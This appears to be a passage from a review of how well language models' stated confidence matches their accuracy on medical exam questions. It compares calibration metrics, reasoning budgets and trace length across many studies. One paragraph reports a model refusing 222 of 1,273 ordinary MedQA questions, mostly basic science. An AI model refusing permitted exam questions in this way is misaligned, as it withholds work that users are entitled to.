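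Claude Sonnet 4.5's lead of 0.003 over GPT-5 is too small to matter. Each specialty had only 100 questions, and in a sample of that size a perfectly calibrated model with 90% accuracy would still show an average gap of about 0.024 between confidence and accuracy, even with all its answers in one bin. GPT-5 had the lower ECE in two other tests, the ultrasound cases of Han and colleagues and the general questions of *ConfidenceBench* (2026). On the latter, GPT-5's ECE was 0.067 and Claude's was 0.110.

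Calibration depended more on the subject of the question than on the choice of model. Averaged over the six models, the ECE ranged from 0.041 for skin diseases, the specialty with the highest accuracy, to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, the specialty with the lowest. All the models were overconfident in preventive medicine, which suggests that their confidence did not fall far enough when the questions became harder. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern outside medicine in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. Boie and colleagues add that some preventive medicine questions may not have a clear right answer. However, they did not control for difficulty, and comparing the best and worst of 20 small samples exaggerates the true range.

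### What an ECE of 0.10 means

Boie and colleagues write that an ECE of 0.10 amounts to confidently wrong recommendations in at least one in ten decisions. This is a mistake, because the ECE is an average gap and does not count wrong answers. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE is its average confidence $\bar{c}$ minus its accuracy, so

$$\text{error rate} = (1 - \bar{c}) + \text{ECE}$$

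The first term is the share of wrong answers a reader would expect from the model's confidence. The ECE is the share of wrong answers beyond that. The number of confidently wrong answers depends on both. To illustrate this, consider five hypothetical models, each of which gives the same confidence to all 100 of its answers.

| Confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Wrong answers | Wrong at 90% confidence or more |
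|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 | 10 | 10 |
| 90% | 80% | 0.10 | 20 | 20 |
| 60% | 50% | 0.10 | 50 | 0 |
| 80% | 90% | 0.10 | 10 | 0 |
| 90% | 90% | 0 | 10 | 10 |

To find out how often a model is confidently wrong, researchers have to count its wrong answers above a chosen level of confidence, because expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't measure this. A model with an ECE of 0.10 can give no confidently wrong answers or 20 in 100, and a model with an ECE of 0 can give 10 in 100.

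### Results by specialty and the closest matched pair

Testoni and Calixto's comparison includes one of the open reasoning models alongside a closely related model without reasoning training, which allows a closer look at the effect of that training. With semantic entropy as the confidence measure, DeepSeek-R1-70B had the lowest average of ECE and Brier score in about half of the 11 specialties. Both reasoning models were often among the three most accurate. Because the Brier score partly depends on accuracy, some of DeepSeek-R1-70B's lead would exist even if its confidence estimates were no more reliable.

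Paediatrics was an exception. DeepSeek-R1-70B was the most accurate model, at 88.6% against 84.8% for Llama-3.1-70B, but its Brier score was worse than Llama's. Testoni and Calixto suggest that gains in accuracy can come with overconfidence. The evidence for this is weak, because the test had a p-value of 0.05 on 145 questions, and with 11 specialties and ten models, at least one such reversal is likely by chance. In the same specialty, DeepSeek-R1-70B's conformal prediction sets included the correct option 96.6% of the time, compared with 87.6% for Llama-3.1-70B.

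Llama-3.3-70B is a closer match for DeepSeek's reasoning model than Llama-3.1-70B, because DeepSeek built the reasoning model from it. The reasoning model was more accurate than Llama-3.3-70B in ten of the 11 specialties. The gain was about 12 points in paediatrics, 11 in infectious diseases and neurology, and less than one in occupational therapy. It did slightly worse in speech-language pathology, but all ten models got only 27–35% of those questions right, barely better than guessing.

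Testoni and Calixto print confidence results for this pair only from their extra run at temperature 1.0:

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.4% | 0.858 | 0.036 | 0.112 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 76.7% | 0.898 | 0.119 | 0.113 |

The two models have almost the same accuracy here, which rules out one of the three explanations. The reasoning model ranked its right answers above its wrong ones more reliably, and a difference of 0.04 is unlikely to be chance with this many questions. But its ECE was more than three times as high, and the two effects cancel out in the Brier score. Its confidence seems to separate right answers from wrong ones better, but its overall confidence level doesn't seem to match its accuracy. The table doesn't show whether the confidence was too high or too low. The result may also be specific to this temperature, since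 DeepSeek-R1-70B was both more accurate and better calibrated at the usual 0.6. The second reasoning model, s1.1-32B, has no matching direct-answer model among the ten.

A model can have a good AUROC without reasoning training. Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest direct-answer model, had the highest AUROC across the specialties, even though it got only about half of the questions right in most common specialties. When a small model can't work out the answer, it may pick a different option each time, whereas a stronger model may repeat the same wrong answer, which semantic entropy can't detect.

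The calibration scores by specialty call for some caution. For GPT-4.1 in speech-language pathology, Testoni and Calixto report an accuracy of 31%, an AUROC of about 0.50, and 0.016 for the average of ECE and Brier score. These figures can't all be right under the usual definitions. An AUROC of about 0.50 means that confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. At 31% accuracy, the Brier score would then be at least about 0.21 (0.31 × 0.69), which puts the average above 0.10. If the chart for the open models uses the same calculation, the claim about half of the specialties is uncertain too. The results at temperature 1.0 don't have this problem.

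### The same scale, used differently

The clearest case of two models using a confidence scale differently comes from a Polish specialist exam. In *Performance of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 in the Polish Infectious Diseases Specialty Exam*, Błecha, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) gave each model 119 questions in Polish in April 2025 and, after each question, asked it to rate its confidence from 1 (unsure) to 5 (completely sure). They published every answer and rating, so readers can count how often each model gave each rating.

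| | GPT-4o (direct-answer) | DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 85 of 119 (71%) | 88 of 119 (74%) |
| Average confidence when right | 4.96 | 4.16 |
| Average confidence when wrong | 4.79 | 3.97 |
| Right among answers rated 5 | 82 of 109 | 14 of 14 |
| Right among answers rated 4 | 3 of 10 | 74 of 104 |
| Right among answers rated 3 | none given | 0 of 1 |
| AUROC | 0.59 | 0.59 |

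Confidence ratings from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 separated correct answers from wrong ones about equally well. The gap in confidence between correct and wrong answers was 0.17 points for GPT-4o and 0.19 for DeepSeek-R1, and the AUROCs were also nearly the same. GPT-4o rated 27 wrong answers 5, or completely sure, while DeepSeek-R1 gave no wrong answer that rating. Each model effectively used two ratings and gave one of them to about nine answers in ten, roughly a quarter of which were wrong. For GPT-4o the common rating was 5, and most of the few answers it rated 4 were wrong. For DeepSeek-R1 the common rating was 4, and the few answers it rated 5 were all correct.

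The reasoning model's most promising result is that all 14 answers it gave its top rating were correct. Random top ratings would produce this result about once in a hundred tries. But 14 answers are few, and a true accuracy as low as about 81% would produce a perfect run one time in twenty. The top rating also helps with only 12% of the questions. Overall, the comparison suggests that the reasoning model uses the scale differently rather than assessing its own answers better.

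GPT-4o almost always rated its confidence 5, but Omar and colleagues recorded an average confidence of 63% for it at a similar accuracy. Dividing 100% among four options seems to produce lower numbers than rating a finished answer, so the way of asking can change a model's apparent confidence without any change in its training. Reasoning models' apparent confidence also varies between studies. Gemini 2.5 was overconfident in the MedMCQA study, but *A comparative study of four large language models in treatment decision-making* describes Gemini 2.5 Pro as overcautious, because it kept to medium confidence on hip impingement cases even when it was right. In that study GPT-5's confidence rose with its accuracy, while DeepSeek-R1 sometimes gave high confidence to conclusions from faulty reasoning. GPT-5 did less well in *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style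 questions*, where the correlation between its confidence and its accuracy was −0.09, about the same as GPT-4o's −0.08, and neither figure differs reliably from zero.

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models* compares Claude Opus 4.7, a 2026 model, with Gemini 3 Pro at diagnosing blistering diseases of the mouth, using 200 answers from each. Their Brier scores for the chosen diagnosis were nearly equal, at 0.104 and 0.109, but Claude's ECE was 0.251 and Gemini's was 0.083. Squaring the ECE gives a rough minimum for the part of the Brier score that comes from miscalibration. This is about 0.063 for Claude, more than half of its total, and about 0.007 for Gemini. Claude therefore either separated right from wrong answers well or made few errors, but its stated confidence did not match its accuracy. That confidence was probably too low, because overconfidence of 25 points would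 mean that at least a quarter of its diagnoses were wrong, which would normally give a much higher Brier score.

### One 2026 model with and without its reasoning

Comparisons between different models can't fully separate the effect of reasoning from the models' other differences. *Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) avoided this problem by testing GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI reasoning model, at its default medium reasoning setting and again with reasoning switched off. In both cases, the model gave its answer and a probability for every option.

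They used three large question sets. MetaMedQA has 1,373 exam questions based on MedQA. In 277 of them, no medical option is correct, so the right answer is "None of the above" or "I don't know or cannot answer". The 500 PubMedQA questions ask whether a research abstract supports a claim. DiagnosisArena-MCQ has 915 difficult cases from journal case reports, and its makers took the wrong options from reasoning models' errors. The last column of the table is calculated from the published percentages.

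| Question set | Reasoning | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | AUROC | Wrong answers | Wrong at 90% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMedQA | off | 80.7% | 95.1% | 0.145 | 0.818 | 265 | 161 |
| MetaMedQA | medium | 82.7% | 97.3% | 0.146 | 0.801 | 237 | 180 |
| PubMedQA | off | 76.6% | 90.6% | 0.140 | 0.786 | 117 | 42 |
| PubMedQA | medium | 78.2% | 92.3% | 0.141 | 0.732 | 109 | 52 |
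| DiagnosisArena-MCQ | off | 79.2% | 88.9% | 0.097 | 0.728 | 190 | 66 |
| DiagnosisArena-MCQ | medium | 82.4% | 90.8% | 0.084 | 0.768 | 161 | 58 |

Reasoning made the model more accurate and more confident on all three sets. On MetaMedQA and PubMedQA, confidence rose as much as accuracy, so the ECE did not change. The model made fewer errors in total but more at 90% confidence or above, so a clinic that reviewed only answers below 90% would have missed 19 more wrong answers on MetaMedQA and ten more on PubMedQA with reasoning on than off. On the diagnostic cases, accuracy rose more than confidence, and all the measures improved.

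AUROC rose in some comparisons and fell in others, and these changes could be due to chance because each condition was run only once. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho describe their findings as preliminary. The MetaMedQA figures depend heavily on the unanswerable questions. With reasoning on, GPT-6 Sol got 94.6% of the 1,096 ordinary questions right, and 148 of its 237 errors were on the 162 questions where it should have chosen "I don't know". The diagnostic cases, where reasoning helped most, may therefore be the better guide to ordinary clinical questions.

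This test measures the effect of the reasoning trace but not of the training. GPT-6 Sol with reasoning switched off still has the weights of a reasoning model, and training may have changed how it estimates its confidence even when it produces no trace. To measure the effect of training, researchers would need to compare a base model with the reasoning model made from it, as with the two Llama-based models. Yoon and colleagues made this comparison on non-medical factual questions where both kinds of model had similar accuracy, and found that the reasoning models were better calibrated. No published study appears to have made it on medical questions with models from 2026.

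The main subject of the GPT-6 Sol study was Jev, a system from TypeSafe AI that picks from a list of options without writing any text. On MetaMedQA, Jev had an ECE of 0.063, much lower than the 0.146 for GPT-6 Sol with reasoning, although Jev's accuracy was only 74.8%. But when the researchers set each system's confidence threshold to accept about half of the questions, roughly 94% of the accepted answers were correct for both. GPT-6 Sol's confidence was too high overall but still ranked its answers usefully, and a threshold fitted to the data corrected for the overconfidence. On the diagnostic cases, Jev's AUROC was only 0.645, and a quarter of the answers it gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

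Standard exam questions may soon be too easy for comparisons like these. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy of 94–96% on the MedQA test questions for GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Fable 5 refused 222 of the 1,273 questions and got 96.6% of the others right, which leaves only 36 wrong answers to estimate an AUROC from. Over 90% of the refusals were on basic-science questions, so a calibration test of its answers would cover a more clinical set of questions than the same test of another model.

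## How confidence changes when a model thinks longer

Switching reasoning on made GPT-6 Sol both more accurate and more confident on all three medical question sets in Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho's 2026 test. Whether longer thinking helps calibration depends on which of the two rises faster. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, track the difference between them, here called the confidence gap, as the reasoning budget $B$ grows:

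$$\text{gap}(B) = \text{conf}(B) - \text{acc}(B)$$

Here $\text{conf}(B)$ is the model's average confidence and $\text{acc}(B)$ its accuracy. A positive gap means overconfidence. In this invented example, a model answers the same 100 questions twice:

| | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| Average confidence | 88% | 95% |
| Confidence gap | 8 points | 13 points |
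| Wrong answers a reader would expect | 12 | 5 |
| Actual wrong answers | 20 | 18 |

With longer reasoning, the model gets two more answers right, but the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy grows from 8 to 13 points. A reader who trusts the stated confidence would expect 12 errors after shorter reasoning but only 5 after longer reasoning.

The ECE can be larger than the gap but never smaller, and neither measure shows which answers gained confidence. Suppose average confidence in the example rose from 90% to 98.5% on the right answers and fell from 80% to 79% on the wrong ones. The gap would still widen by 5 points, but confidence would separate right answers from wrong ones better.

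### How reasoning can lower or raise confidence

A reasoning trace can bring up knowledge that a quick answer would have missed, such as a second disease with the same symptoms, though it adds no new facts about the patient. When the model compares the two diseases, its confidence in its first choice should fall if both fit the patient, and can justifiably rise if the second fits badly.

The same trace can also raise confidence without justification, because the model treats its own earlier sentences as given. Suppose the right treatment depends on whether a rash is allergic, and what the model knows supports a 70% chance that it is. Option B has a 95% chance of being right if the rash is allergic and a 20% chance if it is not. The warranted confidence in B is then

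$$0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.20 = 0.725$$

If the model treats the allergic diagnosis as certain in the rest of its reasoning, it ignores the remaining 30% chance that the rash has another cause and may report 95% confidence. DeepSeek-R1-70B made a similar mistake in the heart murmur case described earlier, when it dismissed the right objection.

Hiremath and Hiremath formalize this second process as hypothesis lock-in. The language model generates a first hypothesis at the start of the trace and never changes it. Every later token depends on that hypothesis, so the text increasingly supports it, and confidence rises with the consistency of the text. Accuracy stays fixed because the hypothesis does, so the gap between confidence and accuracy can only grow. This conclusion follows from the assumptions, but the assumption that a model never revises its first hypothesis is too strong, as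 Hiremath and Hiremath accept.

Their own experiment gives lock-in little support. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small direct-answer model, 47 trick questions with four prompts, which ranged from asking for no reasoning to asking for a thorough check of several approaches. Accuracy rose from 46% with no reasoning to 74% with the most, while average confidence rose only from about 95% to 98%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy halved from 49 to 25 points. They emphasise that the ECE was worst with brief reasoning, but their ECE figures can't be right, because they report 0.015 for the most thorough prompt and the ECE can't be smaller than the gap, which was 0.245. Only 42% of all responses in the study contained a usable answer and confidence, and models may leave out the confidence figure more often when they are unsure.

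### Following confidence along the trace

Yoon and colleagues tracked how confidence changes within a reasoning trace. In one example, they asked a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to name the Athenian reformer who set up the Council of 500. They ended its reasoning early at many points and recorded its answer and confidence at each. The answer was always Cleisthenes, which is correct. Confidence rose after the step that identified him as the council's creator, fell when the reasoning turned to Pericles, and rose again when it ruled Pericles out.

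They then cut the traces for two sets of general-knowledge questions at every tenth of their length. Accuracy hardly changes along the trace on such questions, so any improvement in calibration must come from changes in confidence. The reasoning models became steadily better calibrated as the trace went on. For the distilled model, ECE on TriviaQA, one of the two sets, fell by about 0.007 with each further tenth. The non-reasoning counterparts showed no consistent improvement, and some got worse as they wrote more.

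To find out which parts of the trace mattered, Yoon and colleagues removed them one at a time and asked the same distilled model for its answer and confidence again. These are the results on TriviaQA:

| Trace the model received | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the passage about its own confidence | 72.2% | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without words such as "maybe" and "I think" | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.837 |
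| Only the steps that support the answer | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| No trace | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.689 |

When the trace contained only the supporting steps, the model's ECE was about as bad as with no trace. The benefit seems to come from the alternatives and second attempts, which fits the idea that comparing options keeps confidence down. The one-sided traces left the model overconfident, as we would expect from the lock-in account. This evidence comes from one model. GPT-4.1 removed the hedging words and the alternatives from the traces, so the edited traces may differ from anything the reasoning model would write.

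Direct-answer models also benefited from this style of reasoning. When the prompt included three examples of it, GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029, while its accuracy rose only from 78% to 80%. Extending a finished trace by adding the word "Wait" to make the model continue did not reliably improve calibration.

This study reports better calibration in 33 of 36 comparisons, but that count needs two corrections. On the four harder question sets, it uses only the Brier score and the AUROC. Including the ECE figures from the appendix removes one of the 33, because the distilled model had a worse ECE than its counterpart on the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro (0.105 against 0.094). The main results for two of the six reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, are also identical to three decimal places on all six question sets, which looks like a copying error. With the ECE included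 and Qwen3 left out, calibration is still better in 26 of 30 comparisons.

### More effort from the same reasoning model

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, ran OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both from early 2025, at low, medium and high reasoning effort and asked them to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The questions came from five general sets. One set includes professional medicine among its five subjects, but the paper does not report results for medicine separately.

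On average, more reasoning effort improved both accuracy and calibration, although the study's abstract says that models become more overconfident with deeper reasoning. The effect on calibration depended on whether the extra reasoning produced more correct answers. On GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8% from low to high effort and the expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 5.5%. On StrategyQA, where accuracy was already fairly high, neither changed much. On SimpleQA, which tests recall of facts, accuracy rose only slightly and the ECE rose much more.

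Mei and colleagues also looked at the questions that each model got wrong at all three levels of effort. Accuracy on these is zero, so the ECE equals the average confidence. With more reasoning, it rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and by 2 for Claude, even though their answers were still wrong. Without the AUROC, we can't tell whether confidence in right answers rose even more. If it did, readers could still have used confidence to find the errors.

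They then tested whether a model can correct its confidence by reviewing its reasoning. A fresh session of the same model received the reasoning trace and rated the original answer. A neutral request slightly worsened the average ECE. Asking the model to look for flaws improved ECE in most cases, with the largest gains for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 on SimpleQA. Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident, and the share of its answers with 90–95% confidence nearly doubled. Asking for flaws may just lower all the confidence ratings, which improves an overconfident model's calibration even if it finds no real flaws.

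These findings conflict less with those of Yoon and colleagues than the two abstracts suggest. Yoon and colleagues mostly compared reasoning with little or no such reasoning, while Mei and colleagues compared different amounts of reasoning in models that already reasoned. Some reasoning may improve calibration and further reasoning may add little, as the test with "Wait" also suggests. The models also differed. Yoon and colleagues used open models of about 32 billion parameters, while Mei and colleagues used two commercial products, which responded differently from each other to more reasoning effort.

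The measured benefit of reasoning also depends on how models are asked for their confidence. In their main tests, Yoon and colleagues had models choose from ten labels, such as "highly likely", each tied to a range of probabilities. When they asked for a bare number instead, as Mei and colleagues did, much of the reasoning models' advantage in ECE disappeared. On NonambigQA, the harder of the two general-knowledge sets, the reasoning model had about the same ECE as its counterpart in two of four pairs and a clearly higher one in a third. Its AUROC was still better in every pair. Reasoning seems to improve the ranking of answers more reliably than the overall level of confidence. On clinical questions at temperature 1.0, DeepSeek-R1-70B also had a better AUROC but a worse ECE than the model it came from.

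Two tests from 2026 also had differing results. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), models estimated quantities that included health statistics and gave a 95% interval for each. The intervals contained the true value only 9–44% of the time, depending on the model and its effort setting. Higher effort settings narrowed the intervals without making them contain the true value more often.

*FutureSim* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on forecasts of world events at five levels of reasoning effort. The model's Brier-based score was very poor without reasoning, improved as effort increased and levelled off after the "high" setting. The model worked as an agent that searched for information, so more effort could bring in new evidence, which can't happen when a model answers an exam question from memory.

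### Predicting cancer hazard labels

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) reports the most direct test of thinking budgets on a health topic. It measures how well a model predicts expert panels' ratings of evidence, not how confident the model is in its own answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had to predict how the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) had classified 1,053 chemicals and other exposures since 1971. IARC's panels sort these into five groups by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer in humans: carcinogenic (Group 1), probably carcinogenic (2A), possibly carcinogenic (2B), not classifiable (3) and probably not carcinogenic (4).

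The researchers also used 300 statements from Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reports. Scientists had labelled each statement with low, medium, high or very high confidence. The researchers raised the thinking budget in steps from 0 to 24,576 tokens. In the table, a dash marks a value that appears only in a chart.

| Thinking budget (tokens) | IARC accuracy | IARC overconfidence | Climate accuracy | Climate overconfidence |
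|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.9% | +15.6% | 41.7% | +6% |
| Smallest budgets | 62.4% | – | 45.0% (best, at 64–192) | – |
| 320 | – | +35.6% | – | – |
| 384 | – | – | – | +21.3% |
| 768 | – | – | 35.7% | – |
| 24,576 | 62.2% | – | 41.7% | – |

On the cancer labels, a little reasoning lowered accuracy by 4.5 points, or about 47 of the 1,053 exposures, and the largest reasoning budget did not restore it. Overconfidence more than doubled by 320 tokens. On the climate statements, the number of correct answers out of 300 rose by 10, fell to 18 below its starting point, and then returned to it. These changes are less certain because they involve so few statements.

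"Overconfidence" here means that the model's predicted labels were, on average, higher than the experts'. If Gemini labels a "possibly carcinogenic" chemical "probably carcinogenic", that counts as overconfident, even if Gemini is very unsure of the label. Gemini never stated how likely its answer was to be right. The rise could therefore reflect a tendency to overstate hazards when reasoning about them, which is different from being too sure of a diagnosis. The researchers scored the climate labels from 0 (low confidence) to 3 (very high confidence), but they don't explain where on such a scale they put Group 3, the label used when the evidence allows no classification. The percentages in the table are probably relative to the experts' average label, but the paper doesn't define them.

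Lacombe and colleagues conclude that larger reasoning budgets consistently impair calibration, but the increases they quote end at 320 and 384 tokens, a small part of the range they tested. Larger budgets also may not have produced longer reasoning. In *TimeStampEval* (2025), a test of searching text, a model wrote about 600–850 tokens of reasoning whether its limit was 1,000 or 20,000. Lacombe and colleagues also compared models on the climate statements, and the results complicate their conclusion. The reasoning model Gemini 2.5 Pro overshot the experts' labels by 0.07 on the scale from 0 to 3, while the direct-answer model GPT-4o overshot by 0.28.

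Access to a search engine had a far larger effect on accuracy than any thinking budget. On the climate statements, it raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 48.7% to 89.3% and Flash's from 45.0% to 88.3%. The researchers did not report this test for the cancer labels. They attribute the gain to better evidence, but the IPCC's published sentences end with the confidence label in brackets, so a search that finds the original sentence also finds the answer. The result is therefore weak evidence of how much search would help with a new patient.

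### Thinking budgets on medical exam questions

Bi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Efficiency Frontiers of Thinking Budget in Medical Reasoning*, tested different thinking budgets on exam-style medical questions and mainly measured accuracy. They used 15 sets of 200 multiple-choice questions from seven specialties and a kidney journal. They tested Qwen3, an open model family from Alibaba, and the smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, using budgets of 0, 64, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 tokens and no limit.

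Reasoning improved accuracy by 15–20% in the smaller models and 5–10% in the larger ones. Most of the gain came within the first 256 tokens, and little came after 512. Bi and colleagues also fitted a curve in which accuracy grows with the logarithm of the token budget. With their coefficient, the first 255 tokens alone would add 44 percentage points, far more than they observed, so the curve cannot be used for prediction.

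Qwen3 has a setting that limits tokens, but DeepSeek's models don't, so the researchers let those models write a complete trace and then cut it off at the chosen length. A trace that stops halfway through an argument is probably a worse basis for an answer than a short trace that reaches a conclusion, so cutting traces off may exaggerate the benefit of the first few hundred tokens. Each set had only 200 questions, too few to detect differences of a few points between neighbouring token limits.

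In these results, overconfidence would be most likely to grow beyond 512 tokens, where accuracy is nearly flat and almost any further rise in confidence would be unjustified. Up to about 256 tokens, accuracy rises quickly, so confidence can rise too without widening the gap between them. Accuracy may level off later for other models. In *Medmarks*, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b performed better on medical tasks at high reasoning effort than at medium, but that comparison also measured performance, not calibration.

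No published study appears to have varied the thinking budget over several levels on medical exam questions and reported calibration at each. The test of GPT-6 Sol comes closest, but it compared only two settings, off and medium. A full test would run one current model several times at every effort setting on the same questions, and report the calibration gap, the AUROC and the length of the reasoning traces.

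### Worked examples and repeated sampling in epilepsy

*Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives* (Dani, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tested how eight models without reasoning training, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, respond when the prompt makes them do more work. The models read 1,269 short descriptions of epileptic seizures and estimated how likely each of seven brain regions was to be the source. The correct answers came from patients whose seizures stopped after surgeons removed the region, which is a firmer standard than an exam key.

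Compared with a plain request, a prompt with worked examples of an epilepsy specialist's reasoning raised measured confidence by 21%. Sampling five lines of reasoning and keeping the most typical one raised it by 35%. Correctness, measured by the F1 score, improved by a median of 9.49% with the worked examples and 10.02% with repeated sampling. The F1 score combines the share of a model's predictions for a region that are right with the share of that region's cases it finds. GPT-4 had less room to improve, and repeated sampling raised its score only from 52.3 to 53.4. Two specialists who rated a sample of 81 descriptions scored 48.8 and 46.8.

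We can't subtract one set of figures from the other to get a confidence gap, because the study's confidence measure is based on entropy and describes how concentrated the seven estimates are. If a model gives 70% to the temporal lobe and 30% to the frontal lobe, its confidence is 0.69. If it still gives 70% to the temporal lobe but spreads the rest evenly over the other six regions, its confidence is 0.41. With repeated sampling, the measure uses only the answer the procedure keeps, so disagreement among the five attempts doesn't lower it.

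The Brier score is the better measure here, and it improved most with the same two prompts. At least part of the added confidence therefore went to correct answers, although higher accuracy accounts for some of the improvement. Confidence also rose without worked examples or repeated sampling when the prompt addressed the model as an expert epilepsy specialist instead of an AI assistant. GPT-4's confidence rose by 9% and its F1 score by 14%, while Mixtral's confidence rose by 8% and its F1 score by only 4%. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) found that changing the prompt did not reliably improve calibration on medical images.

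## Reasoning length and hesitation words as signs of a wrong answer

Within its thinking budget, a reasoning model generates the token that ends its trace, so traces can run from a few hundred tokens to several thousand. If a model writes more on questions that are harder for it, a long trace, or one full of "Wait" and self-posed questions, could be a sign that the answer may be wrong. This sign would be easy to check because it requires only one answer, without token probabilities or a stated confidence.

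### Trace length in DeepSeek-R1

In *Medical reasoning in LLMs*, Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1 100 randomly chosen MedQA questions and told it to reply with only the letter of its chosen answer. Nearly all of its output was therefore reasoning, which was on average more than twice as long for wrong answers as for correct ones.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
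| Number | 93 | 7 |
| Average trace length (characters) | 3,648 | 8,118 |
| Standard deviation (characters) | 2,132 | 4,277 |

A t-test that allows for unequal spreads gave a p-value of 0.032. The effect size, Cohen's $d$, is the difference between the averages divided by the pooled standard deviation of the two groups:

$$d = \frac{8118 - 3648}{2321} \approx 1.93$$

This is a very large effect, but seven wrong answers are too few to measure it well. The 95% interval around the difference, calculated from the figures in the table, runs from about 500 to 8,400 characters. One or two unusually long traces could account for much of the difference.

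Moëll and colleagues propose 5,000 characters as a practical threshold and say shorter responses deserve more trust. They don't report how many right and wrong answers fall on each side. If lengths in both groups were normally distributed with the averages and spreads above, the threshold would flag about 77% of the wrong answers (five or six of the seven) and about 26% of the right ones. These estimates are rough because trace lengths usually have a long upper tail. Even if the threshold did flag five of the seven, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 96%. The threshold also came from the same 100 questions it is meant to sort, and nobody tested it on others.

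A threshold of 5,000 characters, or about 1,250 tokens at roughly four characters per token, is unlikely to carry over to another model. Rui, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Inference-Time Compute for Medical Reasoning via Uncertainty Quantification*, ran the open reasoning model Qwen3-32B on MedQA and found an average output of 1,679 tokens. An answer of average length would therefore count as suspect, although 87.5% of the model's answers were right. After they trained the model to write less, its average output fell to 1,120 tokens, below the threshold, while accuracy fell only to 86.2%. A hospital that used a length threshold would have to reset it after every update of this kind.

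### Steps in the displayed explanation

Bajwa and colleagues also connect long reasoning with errors, but they measured a different text. They gave their 162 scenarios to DeepSeek R1 in March 2025 and to Gemini 3 Pro in early 2026, both through the chat interface of the search company Perplexity. In the open-ended version, which had no answer options, they asked for a diagnosis, alternatives, an explanation and references.

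DeepSeek R1 averaged 13.1 reasoning steps per case according to the study's abstract, or 10.7 according to its results table. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 4.4 in both. Gemini got 88.9% of its open-ended answers right, compared with 80.9% for DeepSeek R1.

These step counts come mostly from the explanation shown to the user. Bajwa and colleagues took the number from the model's list ("Step 1", "Step 2") or, if there was none, counted the separate statements in the explanation. Gemini 3 Pro may have produced thousands of tokens of hidden reasoning before giving a four-step explanation. The contrast may reflect how the two products present their answers more than how long they reasoned. Two models are also too few to show that brevity and accuracy are correlated in general.

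According to the abstract, wrong answers also typically had longer chains of reasoning. The evidence is a handful of cases, such as a surgical question on which DeepSeek R1 wrote 56 steps that contradicted each other, and an emergency case with 31 steps that kept restating the scenario. The study doesn't report average reasoning length separately for right and wrong answers. One of its error categories, "overthought or contradictory reasoning", is defined partly by excessive length, so it will inevitably contain long explanations.

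Gemini 3 Pro's errors were unrelated to reasoning length. The clinicians among the researchers judged 17 of its 18 wrong open-ended answers to be reasonable alternatives to the answer key. A rule based on length would be unlikely to flag such answers, and a reader might not want them flagged.

### Harder questions and longer attempts

Long traces could be associated with wrong answers for two reasons. Hard questions may produce both. Alternatively, the model may make a mistake on a question it could have answered, and its trace may grow as it tries to correct it. In that case, longer attempts at the same question would be wrong more often than shorter ones. Moëll and colleagues had only one trace per question, so their data can't distinguish these explanations.

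The difference affects what a user can do about a long trace. Suppose a model answers 900 easy questions with traces of 3,000 characters and gets 97% right, and 100 hard questions with traces of 8,000 characters and gets 70% right. Suppose also that length is unrelated to accuracy among attempts at the same question. Of the answers with long traces, 30% are wrong, compared with 3% of the others, so a long trace is a useful warning. But asking each question twice and keeping the answer with the shorter trace would not improve accuracy.

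#### Length across questions of different difficulty

Rui and colleagues' Qwen3-32B results give some idea of whether harder medical questions get longer responses. The table uses only the medical parts of MMLU-Pro and GPQA. MedXpertQA is a recent set of very difficult, expert-level questions.

| Question set | Accuracy | Average output (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 87.5% | 1,679 |
| MMLU-Pro, medical | 79.7% | 1,770 |
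| PubMedQA | 73.5% | 722 |
| MedMCQA | 72.3% | 1,473 |
| GPQA, medical | 68.5% | 3,009 |
| MedXpertQA | 26.4% | 2,676 |

The model's outputs are longest on the two hardest sets, but length doesn't follow difficulty across the others. The model wrote less than half as much on PubMedQA as on MedQA, although it got more of the PubMedQA questions wrong. PubMedQA needs only a yes, no or maybe, whereas a MedQA question has several options to work through. Length therefore depends on a question's format as well as its difficulty, and a length threshold set on patient vignettes would miss many errors on short factual questions.

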